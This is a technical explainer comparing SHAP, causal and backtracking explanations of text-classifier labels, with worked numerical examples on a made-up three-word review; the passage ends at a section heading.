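# SHAP, causal and backtracking explanations of text classifiers compared

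## Text classifiers, word scores and three questions about a label

A text classifier is a program that assigns a passage of text one of a fixed set of labels. Typical uses are sorting film reviews into positive and negative, filing newsgroup posts by topic, and working out what a bank customer wants from a one-line message. An explanation of a single label identifies which parts of the text the label depended on. The most familiar kind is an attribution, which gives each word (or other feature) a number for its contribution to the classifier's output.

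SHAP, which takes its central idea from game theory, explains a classifier's score by dividing it among the words. Causal methods change a word, or a property of the text such as its sentiment about food, and measure how the score changes. With a backtracking method, the user supposes a different label and works out what different circumstances, and so what different text, would have led to it.

SHAP is much better known outside the research field than the other two methods. In *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, Calderon and Reichart (2024) analysed about 2,000 papers on the interpretability of language systems and found that people who use such systems without developing them tend to choose SHAP and a related method, LIME, probably because the software is easy to apply. No published study seems to score the same words by SHAP, causal and backtracking methods, so part of the comparison has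 to use examples small enough to work out by hand.

### From text to a score

A text classifier is a function that takes a text and returns a probability for each label, with the probabilities adding up to one. An explanation usually concerns the score of one label. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, uses the logit as this score. The logit is the raw number a model computes for a label before converting it into a probability. The usual conversion is the softmax, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results.

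Many text classifiers are fine-tuned encoders. An encoder is a language model, such as BERT, that turns a passage into a list of numbers. Developers add a final layer that outputs one logit per label, then train the whole model on texts that people have labelled. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) compared such encoders with prompted versions of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four standard benchmarks. The encoders matched or beat the larger models in accuracy and were much cheaper and faster. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the accuracy result may not hold for current language models.

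A prompted language model has no separate layer for the labels. The user puts the text and the list of labels into a prompt and gets the probabilities from the model's predictions about the next token (a token is the unit of text a language model works with, often a word or part of one). *BTZSC* (2026) describes a procedure that gives each label a single-character code and applies the softmax only to the logits of those characters. For two labels with logits a and b, the probability of the first is exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)). *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) uses this formula for its labels "safe" and "unsafe".

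Real label names often run to several tokens, so their scores can be computed in more than one way. Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, add up the log-probabilities of a label's tokens, each given the text and the tokens before it, and apply the softmax to the totals. They also try versions that correct for the label's length. Across eleven open-weight models and five datasets, the method of extracting a confidence rarely made a significant difference to accuracy, but it clearly affected how well the confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, confidences computed from label-token probabilities averaged 0.74 to 0.77, whereas asking the model to state its confidence, or sampling several answers and counting, gave 0.57 to 0.66.

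One model with one prompt can yield several functions, depending on how its output is turned into a number. These functions mostly give the same label but different numbers, and SHAP divides the number among the words. A user who reports word scores for a prompted model therefore needs to say how that number was computed.

Some users ignore the probabilities and look for the label in the text the model generates, an option *Beyond the Next Token* (2025) presents alongside next-token prediction. Generation usually involves random sampling, so the same review may get different labels on different runs. The Shapley values behind SHAP assume a function that always returns the same output for the same input, and *llmSHAP* (2025) points out that their guarantees can fail when the output varies. A score computed directly from the token logits avoids the sampling problem.

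### Tokens, words and log-odds

Tokens do not always correspond to words. The SHAP documentation's tutorial *Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification* explains the output of a small fine-tuned encoder on film and television reviews. In one review, the last "sci-fi" receives three numbers: 0.059 for "sci", 0.014 for the hyphen and 0.039 for "fi". Elsewhere in the same review, the nine tokens of "am willing to put up with a lot." share a single number, 0.016, because the software groups some runs of tokens to save computation. Adding the three numbers for "sci-fi" gives 0.112 for the word. Treating the word as one unit from the start may give a different figure, because SHAP would then divide the score among a different set of units. The worked example below avoids this problem by treating each word as a unit.

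The score also needs a scale, which can be probability or log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)), where log is the natural logarithm. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds 0, 0.9 has about 2.2 and 0.99 about 4.6. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 is therefore as large a step in log-odds as going from 0.5 to about 0.92, but less than a quarter as large in probability. For a prompted model with two labels, the log-odds is a − b, the difference between the two logits.

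The choice of scale can change which word ranks first. In the tutorial's second review, "Worth" makes the largest contribution in absolute size to the probability of a positive label, at +0.164, followed by a "but" at −0.114. In log-odds, the same "but" ranks first at −1.739, ahead of "Worth" at +1.247. The software also grouped some neighbouring tokens differently in the two runs, so the scale may not account for the whole reversal.

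### Three questions about one label

Suppose a classifier has labelled a review negative. A user of SHAP asks how to divide the classifier's score among the words. SHAP gets the classifier's score for many partial versions of the review, with some words kept and the rest treated as missing, and averages how much each word adds to the score.

The causal question is how the classifier's score changes if a word is changed. This is a forward question, from word to score, and we can answer it experimentally by deleting or replacing a word such as "boring" and running the classifier again.

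The backtracking question is what would have been different had the label been different. It runs the other way. The user supposes that the review had come out positive and reasons back to how that could have happened: perhaps the writer liked the film, and so wrote something else. ("Backtracking" in this sense comes from the philosophy of counterfactuals and has nothing to do with a reasoning model revising its answer partway through.)

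The causal and backtracking questions suit different purposes. *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (de Aguas and Jullum, 2026) distinguishes finding an action that would get a better outcome from diagnosing which circumstances would have had to differ. A seller whose listing a filter has blocked wants to know which word to remove. A moderator who wants to know why the filter keeps blocking listings from one region is asking for a diagnosis, and the answer may be something no one can edit.

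To state the difference exactly takes a structural causal model, a set of equations that gives each variable's value from its causes and from background variables. von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl in defining it by three components:

- background variables, also called exogenous, which factors outside the model determine
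- the variables that the model does explain
- one function for each explained variable, which computes its value from its causes

Once the background variables have values, the equations fix everything else. Chance enters only through a probability distribution over the background variables.

An intervention sets a variable's value from outside, which cuts the variable off from its usual causes. In the equations, a constant replaces that variable's function and the other functions stay the same. Pearl writes setting A to 0 as do(A = 0).

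*Transporting the Past* (Liu, Fatemi and Sra, 2026) describes a case in which intervention and backtracking give different answers. A factory has two production lines and a common stop signal S. The indicators A and B equal 1 when their line has stopped. The equations are A = S and B = S, and the signal is on, so all three variables equal 1. Had line A kept running, would line B have kept running too? Under the intervention do(A = 0), the signal stays on and line B still stops. Under backtracking, the equations hold, so line A can only have kept running because the signal was off, and line B keeps running as well. Both answers are valid, but someone planning to rewire line A needs the interventional one, while someone reconstructing how events could have gone differently needs the backtracking one.

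In the factory example, only one change to the background fits the supposition. Usually many do, so a backtracking method also needs a rule, called the backtracking kernel, for how plausible each change is.

### The classifier and the world

For a text classifier, "causal" can refer to two different systems, and mixing them up causes a lot of confusion. One is the classifier's computation, in which the words are causes and the score is the effect. The other is the real-world process that produced the words, such as somebody seeing a film, forming an opinion and writing it down.

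Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish the world from the algorithm's input by giving each feature two variables, one for its true value and one for the value the algorithm receives. The two are normally equal, but an intervention on the input can change the second without changing the first. For example, deleting "boring" from a file changes what the classifier receives, but not the writer's opinion or the other words the writer chose.

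*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) deliberately drops the separation to bring causal relations among the real-world features into the explanation. It reserves the name "causal" for Shapley values that include these relations, noting that "interventional" already refers to the version that ignores them. The two terms concern different systems, although they sound similar.

The distinction also helps with an apparent disagreement in the literature. Sarpong and Commey warn that most attributions are associational and become causal only under rarely stated assumptions about how the data arose. Janzing and colleagues hold that the only causal knowledge needed to compute the effect of setting some inputs is that the inputs cause the output. They are right about the classifier's computation, because anyone with access to the classifier can change an input and see the result. Sarpong and Commey's warning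 applies fully once someone treats a word score as a fact about writers or films.

Deletion tests and the simpler forms of SHAP need only the classifier. Backtracking in the full sense also needs a model of how texts come about, because it changes circumstances outside the text. Nobody has a ready-made model of this kind for real reviews. This makes backtracking harder to use in practice, and it is one reason to begin with a case where the whole model is known.

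### A review with three words

The following example is made up, and its numbers don't come from a trained model or dataset. A review contains the words "dull", "boring" and "refund", among others. The classifier's negative score is 0.9 if the review contains "dull", "boring" or both, and 0.1 otherwise. "Refund" and the other words have no effect on the score. The label is negative when the score is above 0.5.

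The world half of the example has four background variables. One is the writer's opinion, which is bad or good with probability 0.5 each. The others are three noises, one for each word, all independent and uniform between 0 and 1. A word appears if its noise is below 0.8 when the opinion is bad, or below 0.1 when the opinion is good. A word therefore always appears if its noise is below 0.1, never appears if its noise is 0.8 or more, and otherwise appears exactly when the opinion is bad.

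The table gives the classifier's score for every combination of words. The last column gives the share of all reviews with that combination, calculated from the world half. For example, the share with all three words is 0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 0.2565.

| "dull" | "boring" | "refund" | Negative score | Share of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | present | 0.9 | 25.65% |
| present | present | absent | 0.9 | 6.85% |
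| present | absent | present | 0.9 | 6.85% |
| absent | present | present | 0.9 | 6.85% |
| present | absent | absent | 0.9 | 5.65% |
| absent | present | absent | 0.9 | 5.65% |
| absent | absent | present | 0.1 | 5.65% |
| absent | absent | absent | 0.1 | 36.85% |

Converting the scores to log-odds would not change the ranking of words in this example. The score takes only two values, 0.9 and 0.1, which become about +2.2 and −2.2, so every difference between two scores grows by the same factor. With trained classifiers the ranking can change, as "Worth" and "but" showed in the tutorial.

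The "dull or boring" rule resembles Pearl's well-known firing squad example, which von Kügelgen and colleagues work through. Two riflemen act on one captain's signal, and the prisoner dies if either of them shoots. The riflemen always act alike, but in the review the noise terms allow a writer with a bad opinion to use "dull" and leave out "boring", so there is more than one history that a backtracking explanation could give.

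The example includes "refund" because the two causal systems treat it so differently. Deleting it from a review never changes the score. But across all reviews, the average negative score is about 0.80 when "refund" is present and 0.36 when it is absent, because writers with a bad opinion tend to use all three words.

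## How SHAP divides a score among words

SHAP divides a score using a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing a joint reward among the players who earned it. In a text classifier, the words are the players and the score is the reward. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the name SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, and a practical way to estimate each player's share.

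A text can be rebuilt from an empty one by adding its words back one at a time, each in its original place. The classifier's score may change whenever a word is added. A word's Shapley value is the change in score when that word is added, averaged over every order in which the words could be added.

The words present at any point form a coalition S, and the value function v(S) gives the classifier's score for that coalition, calculated here by deleting every word outside S. Deletion is only one way to define a "missing" word, and Sarpong and Commey describe the value function as often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution.

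One review from the example contains "dull", "boring" and "refund". Its negative score is 0.9, and the score with all three words deleted is 0.1. The table shows how much each word adds to the score in each of the six orders in which the words can be put back.

| Order of return | "dull" | "boring" | "refund" |
|---|---|---|---|
| dull, boring, refund | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| dull, refund, boring | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
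| boring, dull, refund | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| boring, refund, dull | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| refund, dull, boring | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| refund, boring, dull | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

The first of "dull" and "boring" to be put back raises the score by 0.8, and the second adds nothing. The three averages sum to 0.8, which is 0.9 minus 0.1. The review's other words never change the score, so they would get 0 and the three averages would stay the same.

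Many orders repeat the same comparison, because v depends only on which words are present. The usual formula for a text of n words therefore adds up coalitions instead of orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every coalition S that lacks word i, where |S| is the number of words in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S return before word i. For "dull", the empty coalition contributes 1/3 × 0.8 and the coalition {refund} contributes 1/6 × 0.8. The two coalitions that contain "boring" contribute nothing, so the total is again 0.4.

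### What the axioms promise about a text

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms at once. *SHAP-Based Explanation Methods* (Mosca, Szigeti and colleagues, 2022), a review of SHAP for language, lists them as efficiency, symmetry, dummy and additivity.

Efficiency means the word scores add up to the score of the full text minus the score of the empty text. A classifier returns probabilities even for an empty text, so SHAP explains the difference from that baseline. The axiom fixes only the total. Deleting "dull" alone does not change the score, but deleting "dull" and "boring" together changes it by 0.8. The value of 0.4 is an average over situations like these, and no single deletion in the example produces it.

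Under symmetry, two words that add the same amount to every coalition get equal scores, as "dull" and "boring" do. This also means that synonyms lower one another's scores. If the review also contained "tedious", and any of the three words were enough for a score of 0.9, each would get about 0.27. A long, angry review could have no high-scoring word, even though the classifier is almost certain of the label. In trained classifiers, two words rarely add exactly the same amount to every coalition, because a word's effect depends on its position and its neighbours.

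The dummy axiom gives a Shapley value of 0 to a word that never changes the score, but a word with a value of 0 can still change the score. Suppose a classifier's positive score is 0.5 for an empty text, 0.4 for "not", 0.1 for "bad" and 0.8 for "not bad". Adding "bad" lowers the score by 0.4 when it comes first and raises it by 0.4 when it follows "not". These changes average to a Shapley value of 0, even though deleting "bad" from "not bad" halves the score.

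Additivity means that when score functions are added together, each word's scores add too. If a developer averages two classifiers, each word's score for the combined classifier is the average of its two separate scores. Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, a study of financial text, use the same property to explain why a model prefers one label to another. A word's score for the difference between two labels' outputs is its score for the first label minus its score for the second. Additivity does not imply that words contribute independently within a text. In "not bad", for example, the effect of "bad" depends on "not".

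Lundberg and Lee derive the Shapley value from a different set of properties. They consider explanations of the form φ₀ plus the scores of the words present, and require three things. The explanation must match the classifier's output on the full text, absent words must get 0, and a word's score must not fall when the classifier changes so that the word contributes at least as much in every context. Only Shapley values meet all three requirements. But the theorem applies to a value function that has already been chosen, so two analysts who handle missing words differently can both meet the requirements and still report different scores.

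### Probability or log-odds

The figures above divide a probability, and in this example dividing the log-odds would give the same split. The two splits can differ for trained classifiers because probabilities saturate, meaning that further evidence hardly changes a probability already close to 1.

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) describes a medical note with two warning signs, each enough to mark the patient as urgent. Removing one sign might lower the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. If the log-odds had started at 0, the same loss of 1.7 would have lowered the probability from 0.5 to 0.15. A word's apparent importance, when measured by the change in probability, therefore depends heavily on how much other evidence the text contains.

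SHAP reduces this problem by also averaging over short texts, where the probability is further from its ceiling, but some distortion remains. If a classifier starts at log-odds 0, adds 4 for one word and adds 2 for another, the Shapley values are 4 and 2 in log-odds but about 0.30 and 0.20 in probability. The first word provides twice as much evidence as the second but gets only one and a half times the score. The ranking can change too, as it did for "Worth" and "but" in the SHAP tutorial. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) finds the same for tree-based models.

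Log-odds have the opposite weakness. A fall in probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers the log-odds by 4.6, although few users would care about the difference. The log-odds are infinite at probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, so Delaunay limits probabilities to between 0.0001 and 0.9999. Across four models, removing log-odds SHAP's top-ranked words lowered the log-odds more than removing ordinary SHAP's (p = 0.004 after correction for multiple tests). The difference was not significant when measured in probability (p = 0.606). A test in log-odds naturally favours scores fitted in log-odds, so these results support choosing the scale that matters for the task rather than always using log-odds.

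Users also need to check what the number they are dividing measures. Delaunay studied "decision models", which are language models that return probabilities over a fixed list of options in a single pass. They also return a "confidence", which in four of the five models measures how concentrated the probabilities are. For example, probabilities of 0.896, 0.061 and 0.043 give a confidence of 0.632. SHAP scores for this confidence would show how much each word contributes to the concentration of the probabilities rather than to the support for a label.

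Some commercial models provide no probabilities. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, a blog post on applying SHAP to language models, names GPT-5 and Claude as examples. A user can still score the output as 1 if the model returns a given label and 0 if it doesn't. The SHAP values are then much coarser, because only deletions that change the answer affect them.

### KernelSHAP step by step

A text of n words has 2ⁿ coalitions, which is already more than a million at 20 words. In practice, software has to estimate Shapley values from a sample. KernelSHAP, the general-purpose method that Lundberg and Lee proposed, works as follows:

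1. Draw a sample of coalitions and write each as a row of ones and zeros, with a one for every word kept.
2. Build the shortened text for each coalition and get the classifier's score for it.
3. Fit a linear formula that predicts the score as φ₀ plus the sum of φᵢ for the words present. The fit minimises the squared errors and weights a coalition of k words by (n − 1) / [C(n, k) × k × (n − k)], where C(n, k) is the number of coalitions of that size.
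4. Use the fitted coefficients as the word scores.

The weight is infinite when k is 0 or n, so the formula must match the classifier exactly on the empty text and the full text. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) writes these two conditions as constraints on the regression and develops an unbiased version of the estimator. If the regression includes every coalition, it returns the exact Shapley values. LIME fits a linear formula in a similar way, but Lundberg and Lee point out that its weights are heuristic and don't generally recover Shapley values.

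In the three-word review, each of the six partial texts has weight 1/3, and the fit gives the words values of 0.4, 0.4 and 0. However, the fitted formula models the classifier poorly on these partial texts, with an error of 0.4 on four of the six. For example, it predicts 0.5 for a text that keeps only "dull", where the classifier gives 0.9.

For longer texts, the weights are highest for very small and very large coalitions. If software samples coalitions from a 50-word text in proportion to these weights, about 23% of the samples keep only one word or delete only one, while fewer than 1% keep exactly 25. A few hundred samples therefore contain little information about most combinations of words.

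### Permutation sampling and unstable rankings

Another approach is to draw a random sample of orders, put the words back in each order, and average the change each word makes. The changes along any one order always add up to the full difference, so efficiency holds even for a single order, but individual scores are less reliable. In the example, one order gives "dull" either 0.8 or 0, and an average over 25 orders still has a standard deviation of 0.08 around the true 0.4.

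Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, measured how much Shapley value estimates change with the random seed. They explained a fine-tuned BERT model's labels for 500 Yelp reviews, using five seeds for each setting, and compared the resulting word rankings by rank correlation, where 1 means the same order every time and 0 means no relation.

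| Method and sample size | Rank correlation between seeds | Top five tokens shared | Seconds per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 coalitions | 0.04 | 0.43 | 1.9 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 coalitions | 0.16 | 1.09 | 3.5 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 coalitions | 0.37 | 2.45 | 33.4 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 coalitions | 0.63 | 3.73 | 123.3 |
| Permutation sampling, 25 orders | 0.84 | 3.41 | 183.7 |

The low correlations reflect changes in the ranking of important words as well as unimportant ones. With 200 coalitions, a common setting in published work, two runs on the same review shared about one of their five highest-scoring tokens. Scores were less stable on longer texts. The table doesn't establish which method is better, because permutation sampling with 25 orders requires thousands of classifier calls on a long review. On MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, KernelSHAP with 8,000 coalitions was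 also as stable as permutation sampling with 25 orders (0.76 against 0.75) and took less time.

Yang and colleagues suggest that short runs of words can strongly affect the label, and a small sample may miss the important runs. They also warn against judging stability by average squared error, since two sets of scores can be numerically close and still rank the words very differently.

### Larger units and learned estimators

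One way to save calls is to score phrases instead of words. Chen and Guo did this with FinBERT, a BERT model for financial text, on a sentence reporting strong earnings for the quarter. They fixed "the company reported" and divided the rest into three units, which left eight versions of the sentence to score. "Strong" received 0.95, "earnings" 0.05 and "for this quarter" −0.02. These add up to 0.98, the gap between the sentence's sentiment score of 0.94 and the −0.04 of a neutral sentence that the researchers used as the starting point. (They replaced units with neutral wording where they could, instead of only deleting them.)

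With so few units, SHAP can evaluate every coalition, so there is no sampling error. But the user has to choose the units, and that choice affects the scores. Suppose again that the review contains "dull", "boring" and "tedious", any of which is enough. Scored separately, "dull" and "boring" get about 0.27 each, or 0.53 together. Scored as one unit, with "tedious" as the other, they get 0.4. Likewise, when software adds up token scores to get a score for "sci-fi", the total can differ from the score the word would get as a single unit.

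Software can also choose the groups, and Mosca and colleagues describe two methods that do this. PartitionSHAP arranges the text in a hierarchy of clusters and forms coalitions from them. HEDGE starts from the whole text and repeatedly splits it where the words interact least. Both can score a phrase as well as the words inside it. Mosca and colleagues consider this a better fit for language, where a word's meaning depends on its context.

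Other shortcuts limit which words can be missing together. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018) proposes estimates that consider only neighbouring words. The sliding window in *llmSHAP* calculates Shapley values within a short stretch of text while keeping everything outside it, then moves along and averages the results for each word. If "dull", "boring" and "refund" appeared in a row, a two-word window would give them 0.4, 0.2 and 0. "Dull" and "boring" are interchangeable, but "boring" scores half as much because its position also puts it in the second window, where "dull" is always present.

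Yang and colleagues trained a second BERT model to predict the scores. They trained it on texts scored by permutation sampling, and 5,000 texts were enough for good accuracy. The model processes a new text once, without calling the classifier, and returns a score for each token in less than 50 milliseconds. That is about 60 times faster than KernelSHAP with 200 coalitions, and repeated runs give the same scores.

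However, preparing training data from 5,000 reviews would take about 255 hours on one A100 graphics processor, at 184 seconds per review, and every new classifier needs its own estimator. Training one is only worthwhile for someone who needs to explain the same classifier's scores on many texts. The estimator's answers are repeatable but may still be wrong, because it learns from scores that are themselves estimates.

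### The cost of explaining 50 words

The table counts classifier calls for a text of 50 words, assuming that the software stores each result and reuses it within an explanation.

| Method | Classifier calls |
|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values for 50 words | about 1.1 quadrillion (2⁵⁰) |
| KernelSHAP at common settings | 200 to 2,000 |
| Permutation sampling, 25 orders | up to 1,227 |
| Sliding window of three words | up to 384 |
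| Exact Shapley values for eight phrases | 256 |
| Learned estimator, once trained | 0 |

At a million calls a second, the exact calculation for single words would take more than 35 years. For the other methods, the time depends mainly on how the classifier produces its answer. Delaunay ran several language-model classifiers on a single consumer graphics card and estimated how long a KernelSHAP explanation with 512 coalitions would take. The estimates for the faster decision models were 1.3 to 3.2 seconds. For Gemma4-8B, a general language model, they were about 15 seconds when it scored label tokens directly and 4 to 41 minutes when it wrote out a structured answer or a chain of reasoning each time.

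The shortest of these times seem too low for a long text. They rely on parallel calls and on stored results, which removed 30 to 45% of the queries. But the fastest model peaked at 40 requests a second. At that rate, 512 calls take about 13 seconds, or 7 if stored results replace 45% of them. Larger decision models are much slower. The 27-billion-parameter model took almost two seconds per call, so 512 calls in sequence would take about 17 minutes.

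The number of model calls rises quickly when researchers explain many texts. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) used KernelSHAP to study the effect of 100 adjectives on language models. It sampled 200 coalitions for each of 285 questions, which took 57,000 calls per model, and the whole project made about 1.4 million calls to five models. The paper treats 200 coalitions as precise enough because the strongest adjectives had statistically significant effects across the questions. Averaging across questions smooths out errors in the individual explanations, but someone explaining a single review with 200 coalitions cannot do this.

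### When the classifier's answers are random

So far, each coalition has had one fixed score, but the score can vary when a language model samples its answers. *llmSHAP* determines which axioms still hold in that case, leaving out additivity because it never combines score functions. Its results cover four ways of calculating scores, including leave-one-out, which removes one word at a time from the full text.

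| Calculation | Efficiency | Symmetry | Dummy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, new answer for every query | fails | holds | holds |
| Shapley values, one stored answer per coalition | holds | holds | holds |
| Sliding window | fails | fails | holds |
| Leave-one-out | fails | holds | holds |

Efficiency normally holds because the model's answer for each intermediate coalition is added in one place and subtracted in another, so the two cancel. If the model gives a new random answer each time it is called, the two usually don't cancel. Storing the first answer for each coalition restores the cancellation and also reduces the number of calls.

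The ticks for symmetry and dummy guarantee little when the classifier's answers are random. Dummy, for example, gives a word a score of 0 if its observed effect is 0 in every comparison, which random answers make unlikely. Suppose the classifier in the example returned its usual scores plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The score for "refund" would then vary around 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.037. Storing the answers doesn't help, because the software would keep one noisy answer per coalition and calculate the words' scores from those. All three axioms would hold for the stored answers, but "refund" would still appear to matter slightly.

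Querying the model several times and averaging the answers reduces the noise. With 25 answers per coalition, the standard deviation for "refund" falls to about 0.007, but this takes 25 times as many queries. Efficiency still fails if the software draws a new set of answers for each comparison.

*llmSHAP* includes a small experiment in which GPT-4.1 mini named a likely disease from a list of four to ten symptoms. The value function was the similarity between the answer to a partial list and the answer to the full list. Scores from stored answers were closest to the standard calculation with new answers, leave-one-out scores varied most, and sliding-window scores fell in between. Because the standard calculation is itself random and the experiment used only one model, the results illustrate the trade-off but give little idea of its size for other classifiers. Some classifiers do not have this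 randomness. Delaunay's decision models returned identical numbers for identical requests, which leaves only the error from sampling coalitions.

### When developers retrain the classifier

Even exact scores can change if a developer retrains the classifier. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) compared pairs of models that differed only in the random starting values of their final layers. It used four encoders and four datasets, and included only texts that both models gave the same label. It measured the overlap between the top quarter of tokens in each explanation by dividing the number of tokens in both lists by the number in at least one.

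For KernelSHAP the overlap averaged 65%, so the two lists shared roughly four in five of their tokens. The overlap between a trained model and one with an untrained final section was 29%, so the scores reflected what the models had learned. Given Yang and colleagues' results, some of the disagreement between trained models may come from KernelSHAP's sampling.

Studies that use deterministic methods avoid this ambiguity, although they don't test SHAP. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, fine-tuned 200 models per dataset with different seeds and explained them with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score backwards through the network. When the name "John" marked one class and "James" the other, the explanations were almost identical across models. When the second class had only a random word in place of "John",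 the average correlation between explanations for that class fell to around 0.7. The evidence for that class was then the absence of "John", and a method that scores only the words in a text can't score a missing word.

In a preliminary test on ten sentences, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) ranked tokens by the attention they received and found that 14.5% of neighbouring pairs had an unstable order across five fine-tuned models. Training for three passes through the data instead of one did not change the figure.

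Such differences need not be errors in the explanation. A second classifier could give a negative score of 0.9 whenever "dull" is present and 0.1 otherwise. It would disagree with the first only on reviews that contain "boring" but not "dull", which make up 12.5% of reviews in the example (6.85% + 5.65%). For a review with all three words, the second classifier's exact Shapley values are 0.8 for "dull" and 0 for the other two, and they describe it as accurately as 0.4, 0.4 and 0 describe the first. Loncour and colleagues propose studying the spread of explanations across equivalent models, but acknowledge that a distribution is harder to read than a single set of scores.

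## What stands in for a missing word

The scores of 0.4, 0.4 and 0 came from deleting the missing words, but software can instead replace each one with a mask token (a symbol that marks a gap), a word from another review, or a word that fits the rest of the sentence. Each choice gives a different value function, so SHAP is a family of methods that measure different things.

### Four value functions

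Let k be the words kept in a coalition S. For a randomly chosen review, let K be whatever it has in the positions of the kept words, and G whatever it has in the gaps. The classifier's score is f, and E[ ] is an average over reviews. The four main choices are:

- **Deletion or masking:** v(S) = f(k, m), where m is nothing at all or a mask token in every gap. Sarpong and Commey use the term "single-reference value" when the gaps always get the same fixed content.
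- **Marginal:** v(S) = E[f(k, G)]. The gaps get content from ordinary reviews, whatever the kept words are. Many papers use the name "interventional" for this version.
- **Conditional:** v(S) = E[f(k, G) | K = k]. The gaps get content only from reviews that also contain the kept words. Another name is "observational".
- **Causal:** v(S) = E[f(k, G) | do(K = k)]. The gaps get the content they would have if someone had made the writer use the kept words.

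In the three-word example, filling a gap means deciding whether the missing word is present or absent. The table gives the value functions and the resulting scores for the review that contains all three words.

| | Deletion | Marginal | Conditional | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v with no words kept | 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| v with only "refund" kept | 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| v with "dull" or "boring" kept | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
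| Score for "dull" | 0.4 | 0.17 | 0.130 | 0.17 |
| Score for "boring" | 0.4 | 0.17 | 0.130 | 0.17 |
| Score for "refund" | 0 | 0 | 0.080 | 0 |

With no words kept, the marginal version averages the classifier's score over all reviews. Of these, 57.5% contain "dull" or "boring", so the average is 0.575 × 0.9 + 0.425 × 0.1 = 0.56. Putting back either word raises the score to 0.9, and the other then adds nothing, so the two words share the increase of 0.34. Their scores are less than half as large as under deletion because the baseline is an average over reviews, many of which already contain one of the two words, instead of an empty text.

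The marginal version fills in the missing words without regard to the kept words, but it preserves the links among the missing words. Janzing and colleagues specify that the missing features come from their joint distribution. If software instead drew "dull" and "boring" separately, each present 45% of the time, the starting average would be 0.658 and each word's score would fall to 0.121.

The comparison point can also change which word ranks first. For a linear classifier, marginal filling gives each feature its coefficient multiplied by the difference between its value and its average (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020, *True to the Model or True to the Data?*). Suppose a review contains both "film", which adds 0.5 to the log-odds and appears in 80% of reviews, and "tedious", which adds 0.3 and appears in 2%. Deletion ranks "film" first, by 0.5 to 0.3. Marginal filling ranks "tedious"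 first, with 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.29 against 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for "film", because most reviews contain "film" anyway.

### Credit for a word the classifier ignores

Only the conditional version gives "refund" a score above 0. In two of the six orders, "refund" is the first word put back, and the average then covers only reviews that contain it. About 87% of those also contain "dull" or "boring", so v rises from 0.56 to 0.80. In the other four orders, at least one of those two words is already back, so v is already 0.9 and "refund" adds nothing. Its score is 2/6 × 0.24 = 0.080. The three scores must still add up to 0.34, so the scores of "dull" and "boring" fall by a total of 0.080.

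This doesn't breach the dummy axiom, even though the classifier ignores "refund", because the axiom applies to the value function v, and v changes when "refund" is restored. Janzing and colleagues show the same effect in a smaller example, where two features are each 0 or 1 and always equal, and an algorithm returns the first. When both are 1, the conditional version gives each feature 0.25, although the algorithm never uses the second. The marginal version gives the first feature 0.5 and the second 0.

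The causal version agrees with the marginal one here because no word in the example causes another. All three words depend on the writer's opinion. Making a writer include "refund" would reveal nothing about that opinion, and "dull" and "boring" would appear as often as before.

The same reviews would give different causal scores under a different causal model. Suppose the eight combinations had the same shares because writing "refund" led people to add "dull" and "boring". Making a writer include "refund" would then raise v to 0.80, and the causal scores would be 0.130, 0.130 and 0.080, the same as the conditional scores. Counting words in reviews could not show which causal model is correct. *Causal Shapley Values* makes this point with four causal models that produce the same data. It also splits each score into a direct effect, through the feature itself, and an indirect effect, through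 the other features it influences. When "refund" leads people to add the other two words, its whole score of 0.080 is indirect.

The paper also considers a variant that counts only the orders in which causes come before their effects. In the second story, "refund" would then always come back first and receive 0.24, leaving 0.05 each for the two words the classifier reads. This suits someone looking for a root cause, but it makes the scores sensitive to the assumed causal order. For example, if a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two unrelated inputs is on, ordinary Shapley values give each input 0.25 when the output is 1. If an analyst declares that the first input precedes the second, with a causal link of zero strength, the scores become 0 and 0.5.

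For real reviews, the causal version needs a diagram of which words influence which others, and the data alone can't supply one.

### The dispute over the right version

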